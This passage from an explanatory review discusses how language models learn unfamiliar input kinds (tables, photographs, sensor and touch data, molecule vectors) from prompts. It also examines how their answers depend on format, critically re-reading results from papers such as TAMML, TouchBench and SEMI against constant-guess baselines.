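# How reliably language models learn new kinds of input from a prompt, and how much they depend on its format

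## What does it mean to learn a new kind of input from a prompt?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Engineers train it on huge collections of writing, and the training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. People then give the trained model a prompt, a piece of text to continue. The continuation may be an answer, a translation or a diagnosis.

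A prompt can also introduce a kind of input that the model didn't see in training, such as sensor readings, the structure of a molecule, or a table with unfamiliar columns. The user describes the new input in words, or shows a few examples with the right answers, and then asks about a new case. The user doesn't have to retrain the model, which makes the method cheap and quick. Researchers still disagree about how reliable it is and how much the result depends on the prompt's wording and layout.

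### A prompt and its parts

An animal shelter that wants to know which pets will soon find homes might write this:

```
Say whether each pet will find a home quickly or slowly.

Pet: dog, nine years old, male. Answer: slowly
Pet: cat, two months old, male. Answer: quickly
Pet: cat, three months old, female. Answer:
```

The top line is an instruction. The two lines with answers are demonstrations, examples that pair an input with its answer. The last line is the query, the new input that the model has to answer. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), explains that in such tasks the model computes how likely "quickly" and "slowly" are as the next word, and the likelier word is its answer.

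Researchers call this in-context learning because the demonstrations can improve the model's performance without changing its weights. Only the input text and the activity inside the network change, so the improvement disappears when the prompt is removed.

*A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) gives a formula for learning from a prompt. Let x be the query, Y the set of allowed answers and C the demonstrations. The model M gives each answer y in Y a score, f_M(y, C, x), and the answer with the highest score is the prediction. The user changes C from task to task, while M stays the same. C contains all the colons, line breaks and capital letters in the demonstrations as well as the facts. The formula has no separate term for this layout, so any effect it has comes through C.

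That definition covers only demonstrations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for a wider one that includes instructions, explanations and any other earlier text that improves later predictions. The wider definition suits new kinds of input better, because a user with few examples must rely on a description. Lampinen and colleagues note that in some cases a description of the task helps a model nearly as much as examples do.

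They also separate what a model has to learn from how the prompt presents it. One of their prompts contains only "hello->bonjour", "thank you->merci", and "goodbye->". A plain request for a French translation would convey the same task in a different form.

### How a model takes in pictures, sounds and signals

A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images, audio, tables, sensor signals or molecules. A language model represents each word or word fragment as an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). Training adjusts these vectors until pieces of text with related meanings have related vectors.

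For other modalities, engineers add an encoder, a network that turns an input of one modality into a vector, called an embedding. *TextME* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a different encoder for each modality, including CLIP for images, CLAP for audio and MoleculeSTM for molecules. Ideally, related inputs have embeddings that are close together, even when their modalities differ. One of the paper's test pairs matches a picture caption, "a red sports car speeding on highway", with a description of the corresponding sound, "loud engine roar with wind rushing past". Good embeddings should place the two close together even though they share no words.

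A language model can rarely use an encoder's vectors directly, because they may have the wrong length and their numbers follow the encoder's own scheme. A small network called a projector converts them. If the encoder E turns an X-ray x into a vector E(x), the projector P maps that to P(E(x)), a vector in the space that the language model works in. For example, *Text-centric Alignment for Multi-Modality Supervised Learning* (Tsai, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes Kosmos-2, a model for images and text, as a vision encoder, a linear projector and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

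The alternative is to turn the input into words or numbers and put those in the prompt. Suppose the shelter's cats wear collars that count steps. A row such as 0, 0, 41, 7 consists of digits, which are familiar to any language model. The prompt only has to explain what they mean, which takes a few words, such as "steps per hour, starting at midnight". If the same signal arrives through an encoder and a projector, the language model receives vectors that may resemble nothing in its training, and a sentence of explanation may or may not still help.

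### Three ways the input can change

Researchers use "new input" for several situations, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the others. All are cases of distribution shift, in which the data a system later receives differs from the data it was trained or prompted on.

The hardest kind of new input is a wholly unseen modality. In *Towards Modality Generalization*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2024) distinguish weak and strong versions of this case. In the weak version, an existing encoder maps the new modality into the same embedding space as the old ones, so a classifier trained on embeddings of video and sound can at least process embeddings of text. In the strong version, no such encoder exists. Their example is a model of text and audio that is given bio-signals. Engineers can still train an encoder on the bio-signals alone, but its embeddings lie in a separate space, and the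 classifier has to find what the two spaces have in common.

In the weak version, the shared encoder has already been trained on the supposedly unseen modality, usually with matched pairs such as an image and its caption. Liu and colleagues call such a modality "known" but "unseen". A modality may therefore be unseen for only part of a system. Tsai and colleagues, for example, trained a system on text and tables and then tested it on photographs. A captioning model that had learned from pictures first put the photographs into words, so photographs were unseen only for the classifier at the end of the chain.

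Inputs in a familiar modality can also come from a new domain, such as satellite photographs given to a model trained on everyday ones. The encoder still accepts them and returns vectors of the right length, but the pictures differ statistically from everyday photographs in viewpoint, scale and the absence of a horizon.

Whether an input counts as a new domain or a new modality is partly a matter of convention. A depth map, for example, is an image in which brightness stands for distance, so it could be called either. *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* (2026) deals with such cases. Different visual modalities express the same meaning in different forms, and a model that ties meaning to appearance has to learn a new alignment for each. Liu and colleagues treated modalities as domains, which let them test ten existing methods for domain shift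 on the problem of generalizing to new modalities.

The remaining case is a modality that goes missing or is replaced by another when the system is in use. Each modality may itself be ordinary. Tsai's dissertation, *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025), compares the set of modalities in training, M_T, with the set at use, M_I. Suppose a shelter's system learned from photographs and tables. At use, the photographs may be missing, which makes M_I smaller than M_T. Written descriptions may be added, or the same parts may arrive in a different order. If only written descriptions arrive, the two sets share nothing, and the part of the system that learned from M_T must handle a modality it has not seen. Tsai treats damage within a modality, such as a blurred image or dropped words, as a separate problem of robustness.

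### Content and format

A record from the shelter illustrates the other important distinction. PetFinder, a public dataset of animals up for adoption, has a row for each pet and columns for type, age, breed, gender, colour and more. Here are a few of these facts about one cat, written in three forms.

As a sentence:

```
The pet is a black female cat, three months old.
```

As "column is value" statements:

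```
The type is cat. The age in months is 3. The gender is female. The colour is black.
```

As comma-separated values:

```
type,age in months,gender,colour
cat,3,female,black
```

All three give the same four facts about one animal but differ in format. Format means the features of a prompt that can vary without changing its meaning, such as separators, capitals, spacing, field labels and the wording of a template. The statements follow one of nine ways to write a table row for a language model that were tested in *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022). Many other formats exist, including JSON, Markdown, HTML and lists of lists (*Large Language Models(LLMs) on Tabular Data*, 2024).

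Tidying the format of an input can easily change its content by accident. The raw PetFinder file holds codes instead of words. According to *Predictive Analysis on Pet Adoption Speed*, a 2 under type means a cat and a 2 under gender means a female. If the header is dropped and the codes are kept, the first three values for this cat become "2,3,2", and a reader cannot tell what animal they describe. Hegselmann and colleagues deliberately removed the column names in one test and attached them to the wrong values in another, to find out whether the names contributed anything.

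Studies differ in how strictly they define "the same meaning". *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines it with a small grammar. A field consists of a descriptor ("Type"), a separator (a colon and a space) and a slot for the data, and a spacing string joins the fields. Two formats are equivalent only if they have the same structure and descriptors, though separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style may vary. "Type: cat" and "TYPE: cat" are therefore equivalent, but the sentence and the comma-separated row above are not equivalent to them.

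*Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) uses a broader definition of format, with four formats that range from slight changes in layout to quite different organisations of the same question. The narrower definition gives more assurance that only the format has changed, but the broader one is closer to what happens when two departments export the same data.

*Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) compares formats and notes that they also differ in how easily a reader can recover the content. Comma-separated values are short, but they carry little structure, and a comma inside a value can be mistaken for the end of it. JSON keeps the structure but is longer. Sentences are easy to read but depend on a good template. So if performance drops after a change of format, the new format may simply be harder to parse.

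### If only the format changes

If the shelter's model answers "quickly" when it gets the sentence and "slowly" when it gets the comma-separated row for the same cat, it is unclear what the model has learned. Similar inconsistency occurs in real models. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that ten leading models changed between 8.5% and 61.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the test, when only the order or placement of a prompt's parts changed.

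The model may have learned the link between age and adoption from the demonstrations, but read one format less well than the other. If so, a better conversion of the data would solve most of the problem.

A less favorable interpretation is that the demonstrations taught the model very little, and their layout only triggered a task it had already learned in training. A different layout triggered a different task, or none. Jurafsky and Martin partly support this view, writing that demonstrations seem to help mainly by showing the task and the form of the output, more than by giving the right answers. That may be enough for everyday tasks such as handling product reviews, since the training data included thousands of them. It would be a serious weakness for a new kind of input, because the model would have learned no suitable task in training.

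A single changed answer isn't enough to tell which of these readings is right. Stable answers are weak evidence too, since a model that outputs "quickly" for every animal will give the same answer in every format. A useful experiment therefore needs two tests, one that changes only the format and one that changes only the content. There is good reason to think a model has learned from the content only if its answers stay the same in the first test and change in the right direction in the second.

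The difference matters most when inputs change after a system is already in use. Tsai and colleagues describe a hospital that trains a diagnostic model on X-ray images and doctors' written diagnoses, and later wants patients to report their symptoms aloud. Collecting recordings and adapting the model to them, the usual approach, takes time and money that putting the speech into text could save.

But a transcribed complaint does not look like a doctor's note. In their example, a patient reports being "a little bloated for two weeks" and having "only three bowel movements". A doctor would want both facts, though the patient gives them in the first person, without field names or a set order. This difference should do little harm if the model learned from the content of the notes, but if it learned from their form, it may give a different diagnosis for the same illness.

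Their system handles this by having a language model rewrite the complaint in the style of the training data, with entries such as "Symptom is Bloating" and "Duration is Two weeks". But the rewriting loses detail. It changes the three bowel movements to "difficulty with bowel movements", which omits the number.

The hospital would also have trouble noticing such errors, because it chose this approach to avoid collecting recordings and so has few with known diagnoses to check the answers against.

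## How does turning every input into text let a model accept new kinds?

Tsai and colleagues named the system in the hospital example TAMML. Its language model turns every input into text, guided only by the instructions and demonstrations in its prompts. A smaller network, the classifier, then predicts the answer from that text. Engineers train the classifier on labelled examples. If a new modality arrives, they write new prompts and use the same classifier without retraining it.

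A language model uses in-context learning to convert each input into text, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way makes a prediction from that text. For a photograph, the classifier receives only a paragraph about it. That paragraph helps only if it is similar enough to the ones the classifier was trained on.

### From a photograph to a prediction

Suppose the shelter trained its classifier on table rows and now has only a photograph of each pet. TAMML first converts the photograph to text. In most of the experiments, it used GPT-4 with vision, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to write a detailed caption. It converts table rows with the "column is value" template and leaves text written by people unchanged. If a pet has several kinds of data, TAMML joins their texts in a fixed order.

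The caption still reads like a caption, so a language model rewrites it, as it did the patient's complaint. The prompt contains three samples of the training text and an instruction to keep the original information. For the shelter's cat, the change might look like this:

```
Caption:    A small black kitten is lying on a blue towel.
Rewritten:  The type is cat. The colour is black. The age is young.
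```

This rewriting happens only when the system is in use, since the training text already has the right style.

The language model also summarises the text of both training inputs and new inputs. It writes the first summary by following instructions about style, then uses that summary as the demonstration for all the others, which keeps their wording similar. If a patient has both a scan and a pathology table, the summary combines the two and leaves out repeated information.

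Separately, the language model receives a description of the prediction task and adds its own prediction, with an explanation. In the medical example, it adds that a blocked colon may rupture and needs immediate treatment, which neither the scan's caption nor the table mentioned. This step brings in outside knowledge, but it also gives the classifier another model's guess at the answer, so a correct final prediction may depend as much on that guess as on anything the classifier learned.

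The finished text goes to Longformer, a transformer for long documents. TAMML averages the vectors that Longformer produces, and a small network turns the average into a class or a number.

### Results on pets, rentals and advertisements

In the main tests, the training and test modalities never overlap (M_T ∩ M_I = ∅). Each dataset has text, images and tables, which allows twelve training-test combinations. For example, a classifier might train on text alone, or on text and images together, and then be tested only on tables.

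The PetFinder task is to predict how quickly a pet will find a home from a written description, a profile photo and a table of basic facts. Tsai and colleagues used 13,453 listings. The Airbnb task is to predict the price of each of 12,184 rentals from the host's descriptions, photographs, and a table with location, ratings and review counts. The Avito task is to predict how likely each of 7,000 advertisements on the classifieds site is to lead to a sale.

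In the methods compared with TAMML, each modality has its own encoder, and a generative model alters the embedding of a new input until it resembles those from training. Tsai and colleagues adapted three existing methods for editing or restoring images, SDEdit, DDRM and Idinvert, to do this.

With GPT-3.5 as its language model, TAMML had an average accuracy of 0.355 on PetFinder, against 0.289 for SDEdit, the best competitor. The other two tasks, Airbnb and Avito, use mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and truth, so lower is better. TAMML's average error on Airbnb was 0.411, against 0.693 for the best competitor. On Avito, its errors were less than half of its competitors'.

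The PetFinder scores are hard to judge without knowing how often a constant guess would be right. The public training file has 14,993 listings, which fall into five unequal classes:

| Class | Time to adoption | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same day | 410 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 1 to 7 days | 3,090 | 20.6% |
| 2 | 8 to 30 days | 4,037 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 31 to 90 days | 3,259 | 21.7% |
| 4 | Not adopted after 100 days | 4,197 | 28.0% |

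A program that puts every pet in class 4 is right 28.0% of the time. That share may differ slightly in the 13,453 listings that Tsai and colleagues used, but it can't exceed 31.2%, even if every listing they left out came from another class.

SDEdit scored 0.289, barely better than this constant guess. Its scores on the twelve combinations all lie between 0.281 and 0.293, as we would expect if it assigned nearly every pet to the most common class. The embedding-based methods seem to have transferred almost nothing to the new modality.

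TAMML scores about 7.5 percentage points above the constant guess, a modest gain that depends on the language model. With the smaller Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, the average was about 0.31, only three points above the constant guess.

PetFinder is a hard task even when nothing changes between training and use. With the same modalities in both, TAMML scored between 0.369 and 0.408. A classifier using table embeddings scored 0.429, so turning a table into text lowers the score when there is no mismatch to fix. For photographs, captions did better than image embeddings, scoring 0.369 against 0.273, which is below the constant guess. If an encoder extracts so little from photographs, its failure to help with other modalities is weak evidence about embeddings in general.

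In a student project on the same data, *Predicting Adoption Speed for PetFinder*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2019) reached 59% with a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. This higher figure isn't comparable with the earlier result because it measures balanced accuracy, on which a constant guess apparently gets about 50%. They also warned that class 0 has too few pets to show how well a model predicts it.

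Tsai and colleagues ran a fairer comparison of text and embeddings using Flamingo and Kosmos-2, which can each produce both from the same picture. On PetFinder, classifiers that had learned from captions still lost less accuracy when the test modality changed (0.07 to 0.12) than those that had learned from embeddings (0.10 to 0.21).

They also tried four captioning models and concluded that the choice mattered little, since the averages ranged only from 0.293 to 0.307. But every score was so close to that of the constant guess that a better captioner would have been hard to detect.

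### Why templated tables failed

To find out which steps mattered, Tsai and colleagues added them one at a time. The last two rows of this table are averages of their PetFinder scores:

| Training → test | Text only | + summary | + reasoning | + rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table → text and image | 0.194 | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.360 |
| Table → text | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.327 | 0.364 |
| Table → image | 0.196 | 0.357 | 0.353 | 0.364 |
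| Other nine combinations | 0.304 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.352 |
| All twelve | 0.277 | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.355 |

Converting everything to text was not enough by itself, since the average score of 0.277 is no better than the constant guess. Classifiers trained only on templated tables did worst, scoring about 0.19 in the three combinations that tested them on other inputs. Summaries raised these scores to between 0.306 and 0.366, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall improvement from summarising. The other nine combinations gained 0.009 on average.

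The most likely explanation is a mismatch of style. Every training example had the same sentences in the same order, and only the values changed. A network can do well on such text by learning what a value means at a particular position. A caption or a rescuer's description may state the same facts, but not in the positions where the classifier learned to find them.

Missing information can't have been the main problem, because summarising raised accuracy by 0.11 to 0.17 in these cases without supplying it. For example, neither a photograph of a cat nor a summary of its caption shows whether the cat is vaccinated.

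Tests in the opposite direction give some further support. Classifiers trained on descriptions, captions or both scored 0.297 to 0.310 on templated tables before any summarising. Their scores did not collapse, though they were only slightly above the constant guess. Training on more varied sentences may have made the classifiers less dependent on one layout.

A score of 0.19 is also odd because it is well below the constant guess. A classifier that put every pet in class 1 would be right about 21% of the time, and the three scores are close to that and to one another. Perhaps the unfamiliar sentences led the classifier to give nearly every pet the same label. Similarly, a method in the paper that adapts a classifier using unlabelled examples of the new modality scored exactly 0.195 on three different combinations.

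The experiment changed more than format, though. Summaries leave out information, and a language model can add details that weren't in the original. Tsai and colleagues also trained the classifier on summaries, so the training and test text changed together. The rewriting step is closer to a pure change of style, because they prompted the model to preserve the information. It raised average accuracy from 0.334 to 0.355, but accuracy fell from 0.336 to 0.319 when a classifier was trained on images and tested on text.

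Tsai and colleagues also measured the average distance between the embeddings of images and text, which fell from 10.2 units before summarising to 0.4 afterwards. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the content survived, because summaries that had lost everything distinctive about each pet would also lie close together.

Some of the same researchers later reported that converting modalities to text can also make the final predictions less robust (Tsai, Yen and colleagues, 2025, *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting*).

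### Household sensors as sentences

A motion detector in a hallway gives little more than a time and a signal. Unlike a table, it has no column names for a template to use, so somebody has to supply the words. Dhekane and Ploetz (2025), in *Thou Shalt Not Prompt*, did this for homes with motion, door, pressure and other sensors. Their system has to recognise a resident's activities, such as sleeping, cooking or taking medicine.

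A fixed template turns each stretch of sensor data into a short summary. It gives the time of day, the duration, the two commonest locations and the two busiest sensors. A summary might contain these statements:

```
The activity lasted 20 minutes, from 7:10 to 7:30 in the morning.
It took place mainly in the kitchen near the stove, and partly in the dining room.
The busiest sensors were the motion sensor by the stove and the fridge door sensor.
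```

Dhekane and Ploetz also wrote one sentence about each activity, with its usual duration, its place and any sensor that is typical of it. A sentence encoder turns both kinds of text into embeddings. The system then chooses the activity whose description has the embedding most similar to that of the summary:

```
prediction = the activity k with the highest sim(E(summary), E(description of k))
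```

Here E is the encoder and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The method needs no sensor data for training and never prompts a language model. Dhekane and Ploetz wanted to avoid sending private data out of the home, relying on an outside service, and getting different answers whenever the provider updates its model.

They tested the method on six public datasets. Accuracy was 0.71 in Aruba, a dataset from one home, and ranged from 0.46 to 0.81 across all six. In Aruba, it fell to 0.09 without the summaries and to 0.02 without the activity descriptions. Accuracy also fell sharply in the other homes when either was removed, except in Milan, where it fell only from 0.63 to 0.48 without the descriptions.

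The style problem from TAMML hardly arises here, because the same people wrote both texts and put the same kinds of facts in each. They intended the descriptions to lie close to the summaries in the embedding space. The method needs no labelled data, but it does need someone who knows each home, including its floor plan and where its sensors are. The researchers also added rules for special cases. For example, one dataset includes phone calls, and a summary of the busiest sensors would probably miss the phone, so the template always mentions it.

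Even with well-chosen words, accuracy depends on the network that encodes them. When Dhekane and Ploetz switched to an encoder made for detecting paraphrases, accuracy in Milan fell from 0.63 to 0.33, although every sentence stayed the same. Replacing cosine similarity with distance changed none of the scores. If all the embeddings have the same length, the scores can't change, because both measures rank the activities identically.

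Many of the remaining errors concern facts that the text doesn't contain. In Cairo, a dataset with two residents, the system often confused one person's sleep with the other's, which produces much the same summary. Labelled examples helped somewhat. With up to five per activity, a score that penalises both missed and false detections rose by about 13.5% in five of the six datasets. But the score varied a lot with the choice of examples, and in some homes adding more lowered it.

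### Touch as statistics, raw numbers or a picture

Touch data allowed a more direct test of how to write a signal down. For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) recorded five people handling everyday objects. Each wore a head-mounted camera and a glove with 137 sensor channels, most of them for pressure. In the main task, a model gets two clips and must judge, for instance, which bottle is fuller or which ball is firmer. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

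Some of the properties are visible in the video, such as the liquid in a transparent bottle, and others are hidden, such as the liquid in an opaque one. With video alone, four models that accept images averaged 66.4% when the property was visible and 49.8% when it was hidden. Touch data could therefore help a lot in the hidden cases.

The researchers condensed each glove recording into 34 statistics, including peak force, contact area and vibration, and wrote them in the prompt as one line of text with plain names. They compared this with a list of pressure values, taken every fifth of a second, and with a picture of the pressure across the glove. These are the percentages correct on hidden properties when the models received touch data and no video:

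| Model | 34 statistics | Raw numbers | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.7 | 65.7 | 56.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.2 | 60.9 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 69.7 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| Claude Opus | 71.2 | 69.4 | 70.9 |

None of the four models had been trained on the glove, and all did better with statistics than with raw numbers. Compared with statistics, the picture worked much worse for the two smaller models but equally well for the two Claude models, so the best format depends partly on the model. When the models also received the video, all four did best with statistics.

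However, the three versions don't have exactly the same content. The raw numbers covered total pressure and the fingertips but left out the vibration and wrist measurements. This probably matters little, because accuracy changed by about one point at most when Zeng and colleagues retrained a model without either group.

A control condition tested whether the models used the numbers at all by pairing each clip with the statistics of a different clip. The line kept its format, vocabulary and plausible values, but described the wrong event. Without video, this swap lowered Qwen's accuracy from 69.8% to 50.1% and InternVL's from 64.2% to 49.1%. The layout alone gave no benefit, so the improvement came from the content.

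Zeng and colleagues also asked each question with the two clips in the opposite order, and the results support the same conclusion. Claude Opus chose the same clip both times for 48.8% of the hidden pairs when it had only the video, and for 92.0% when it had only the touch statistics.

The text helped much less with questions about a single clip, such as whether a ball is firm. On hidden properties, adding touch to video raised average accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.1%. The glove's readings have no calibrated unit. A higher peak force shows which of two balls is firmer, but a model given one reading has nothing to compare it with. Demonstrations might have supplied a scale, but the prompts contained none.

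A language model also seems to miss some of the information in the statistics. On new objects, a conventional method based on decision trees got 70.3% of comparisons right from the same 34 numbers, while Qwen got 62.7% right from the touch text, even after fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights) on recordings from other people. Qwen got 74.9% right when it was also given the video.

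Zeng and colleagues built a much larger test from 20 hours of public recordings, with 17,544 questions about which of two actions involved more force, contact or time. Random guessing among three options gives 33.3%, but a simple classifier that saw only the captions of the two actions scored 59.8%, so chance is a misleading baseline here, as it was with PetFinder. Qwen and Claude Sonnet, prompted directly with video and touch text, scored just under 58%. After fine-tuning, Qwen reached 75.5%. On a sample of the questions, its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 49.7% when the touch text came from other clips.

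Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the hidden properties in the original recordings, to 73.1% with video and touch text together. The evidence covers only five people, and the gain over video alone ranged from 0 to 12 points depending on who wore the glove. Some properties couldn't be conveyed in any format because the sensor never recorded them. The glove takes about 98 readings a second, too few to capture a phone's vibration.

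Text worked better here than the encoder that Zeng and colleagues trained for the glove. With that encoder, the model scored 67.3%, no more than with video alone. But this was a single encoder trained on little data, and others have had more success with vectors. Hong and colleagues, for example, need only text descriptions to connect a new modality's encoder to a language model.

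## Can a model use an unfamiliar input without a description in words?

Describing an input in words takes work and loses detail. Several groups have therefore given a language model an encoder's vectors instead, or trained it on artificial inputs in the hope that the skill would carry over to real ones. These methods still almost always involve words, since the prompt usually states the question in words and many encoders were trained on captions.

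### Molecules as vectors in the demonstrations

Chemists often write a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of characters representing its atoms and bonds (ethanol is "CCO"). In *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?* (2025), Zhang, Fang and colleagues replaced these strings with vectors from Uni-Mol, an encoder for molecules. They call the method in-context representation learning.

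Each demonstration contained a molecule's vector, a question in words and the measured answer, such as the molecule's solubility. In the main tests, Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model, received 20 demonstrations and then predicted the values for three new molecules from their vectors. The vectors came from Uni-Mol, a model that had already learned about molecular structure. Llama had not been trained to read them, so it had to learn how they related to a property like solubility from the demonstrations.

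The simplest version writes the vector into the prompt as digits. A full vector would take up too much space, so Zhang and colleagues first shortened it to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

The other versions insert the vector directly among the embeddings of the prompt's words, where it takes the place of a single word fragment. They first bring the vector to the right length, either by adding zeros to the end or by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, which acts as an untrained projector.

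Zhang and colleagues prove that a random matrix roughly preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Most trained projectors also contain a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. In an untrained projector, this step makes the vectors more similar. It would raise the cosine similarity of two unrelated vectors from 0 to about 0.32. (The paper's proof gives 0.5, but the exact value is 1/π.) Zhang and colleagues left this step out, and errors were lower without it.

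### Matching the mean and the spread

A vector of the right length can still have values far larger or smaller than the language model's own embeddings. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues drew on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. In practice, they adjusted each dimension j separately:

```
shift_j   = mean_j(target) − mean_j(source)
scale_j   = sd_j(target) / sd_j(source)
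aligned_j = scale_j × source_j + shift_j
```

The source is the set of projected molecule vectors, and the target is a set of the language model's embeddings, either of the SMILES strings or of the 20-number strings. The standard deviation is written as sd. The shifts and scales take about a second to compute and then stay fixed.

Suppose that in one dimension two molecules have the values 1 and 3, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The target has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1:

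```
scale = 0.1 / 1 = 0.1
shift = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5

As printed:               0.1 × 1 − 1.5 = −1.4         0.1 × 3 − 1.5 = −1.2
Subtract the mean first:  0.1 × (1 − 2) + 0.5 = 0.4    0.1 × (3 − 2) + 0.5 = 0.6
```

Both versions give the right spread, but the printed formula gives a mean of −1.3 instead of 0.5. The printed formula is exact only if the source mean is 0 or the scale is 1. The usual formula subtracts the source mean before scaling.

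Even a perfect match aligns the two sets of vectors only as a whole, without pairing each vector with its counterpart. Ethanol's vector will have values of a normal size for the language model, but it may be far from the embedding of "CCO".

### Random noise as a control

To check whether the model used the chemical information in the vectors, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with random noise. Each molecule had its own fixed noise vector, which identified the molecule but contained no information about its structure.

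This table gives the results on two solubility datasets, ESOL and AqSolDB. The error is the root mean squared error, so lower is better. Solubility is on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten in solubility. The correlation is 1 if predictions rise in a perfect straight line with the true values and 0 if there is no linear relation.

| Molecule given as | ESOL error | AqSolDB error | ESOL correlation | AqSolDB correlation |
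|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES string | 1.16 | 1.92 | 0.465 | 0.596 |
| 20 numbers, as text | 1.11 | 2.91 | 0.291 | 0.075 |
| Vector padded with zeros | 1.73 | 4.01 | 0.155 | 0.027 |
| Random projection | 1.69 | 4.02 | 0.125 | 0.035 |
| Projection matched to SMILES embeddings | 1.19 | 4.06 | 0.270 | 0.115 |
| Projection matched to number-string embeddings | 1.24 | 3.25 | 0.227 | 0.215 |
| Random noise | 1.41 | 3.95 | 0.123 | −0.026 |

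On ESOL, noise had a lower error (1.41) than real molecule vectors with random projection (1.69) or zero padding (1.73). The correlations for noise (0.123) and random projection (0.125) were almost the same, so neither ranked the molecules better. This suggests that noise gave the model no more information about solubility than the real vectors did. The difference in error must come from the overall level and spread of the predictions.

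The likely reason is how much the vectors differ from one another. Uni-Mol's vectors for different molecules are very similar, and a random projection preserves that similarity. Zhang and colleagues found that the model then gave much the same set of numbers for every batch of molecules, mostly in a different order. The noise vectors differ clearly from one another, and that was apparently enough to lower the error by 0.28, even though they contain no chemical information.

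The errors look even worse when compared with a constant guess, which the table doesn't include. A program that guessed the average solubility for every molecule would have an error equal to the standard deviation of the true values. The published scores limit how large this error could be, because predictions with error e and correlation r are possible only if the standard deviation is at most e/√(1 − r²). This upper limit is 1.16 for ESOL, calculated from the row for 20 numbers, and 2.39 for AqSolDB, calculated from the row for SMILES strings.

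A constant guess would therefore have a lower error than every vector inserted as an embedding, on both datasets. Random guesses with the same spread as the true values would have an error √2 times that of the constant guess, or at most 1.64 and 3.38 on the two datasets. Random projection did no better than these random guesses.

The model got some information from the matched vectors. Their correlations were about twice those of noise on ESOL, and 0.115 and 0.215 against roughly zero on AqSolDB. They also had higher correlations than noise on two of the other three molecular datasets. Correlation is better evidence here than the error because it doesn't depend on the level or spread of the guesses. Adding demonstrations also improved results with the matched vectors but did little with the unmatched ones, as we would expect if the model was learning from the prompt.

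Still, the noise was not shifted and scaled, so the comparison changed both the content and the statistics of the input. Noise with the same mean and spread as the matched vectors would be a fairer control. Zhang and colleagues also averaged only the best three of ten runs, which may explain why noise had a correlation above zero on ESOL.

Results were clearer with pictures and sounds, for which Llama had no text version to use instead. The tests used image and speech encoders, with 50 classes from each of four datasets. Matched vectors gave accuracies of 12% to 18%, while noise gave 0.6% to 1.4%. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, or 6% if the model has three tries, as the paper's label "top-3" implies. The model therefore extracted some information from the vectors, but far too little for practical use.

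When the prompt also contained the SMILES string, the information in the vectors seemed to add almost nothing. On ESOL, adding matched vectors raised the correlation from 0.465 to 0.542, but adding noise raised it to 0.540, so the improvement doesn't show that the model understood the vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any distinctive extra vector may act as a pause that gives the network more computation before it answers.

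In a separate test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, projectors given a little training on captioned molecules predicted solubility less accurately than the untrained projector with shift and scale. Their errors on the ESOL solubility dataset were between 1.21 and 1.37, compared with 1.14 for the untrained projector.

### Generating a projector from a few samples

In *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork (a network that produces weights for another network) to adapt a projector to each new modality. They call the method SEMI.

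In the first stage, they trained one shared projector on captioned images, sounds and videos, including 590,000 image captions. They did not change the encoders or the language model (Llama 3.1 8B in the main tests) at any stage.

The second stage trains the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork takes an instruction and some captioned samples from one modality, all as embeddings, and produces an adapter, which is a small set of changes to the projector's weights. Other samples from the same modality then pass through the adapted projector to the language model, which describes them, and the errors in its descriptions provide the training signal.

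The adapter keeps the hypernetwork to a manageable size. If a layer of the projector has a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, the hypernetwork would need a million outputs to generate every weight. SEMI instead generates two smaller matrices and adds their product to the original. If these are 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000, the hypernetwork needs only 20,000 outputs.

Training on only three modalities gives the hypernetwork little practice at adapting to new ones, so İnce and colleagues applied random rotations and reflections to the embeddings. These change every number in an embedding but preserve the distances and angles between embeddings. For the hypernetwork, each transformed set is like the output of another encoder.

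In the last stage, the system receives a few captioned samples of a new modality. The hypernetwork produces an adapter from them, and ordinary training on the same samples then refines the projector. This isn't in-context learning in the strict sense, because the samples change the projector's weights and don't appear in the language model's prompt, which contains only the instruction and the new input.

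İnce and colleagues held back four kinds of input. They class satellite and galaxy images as new domains, and motion-sensor readings and molecules as new modalities. They compared their method with a projector trained from scratch, the shared projector with further training, and the shared projector with an ordinary adapter.

According to the paper, a projector trained from scratch needs 64 times as much data to match SEMI with 32 samples. The paper does not name the dataset behind this figure, but it fits the results on molecules. The scores here are BLEU, which measures how many short phrases a caption shares with a reference caption:

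| Captioned molecules | SEMI | Shared projector, trained further | Projector from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.93 | 0.75 | 3.59 |
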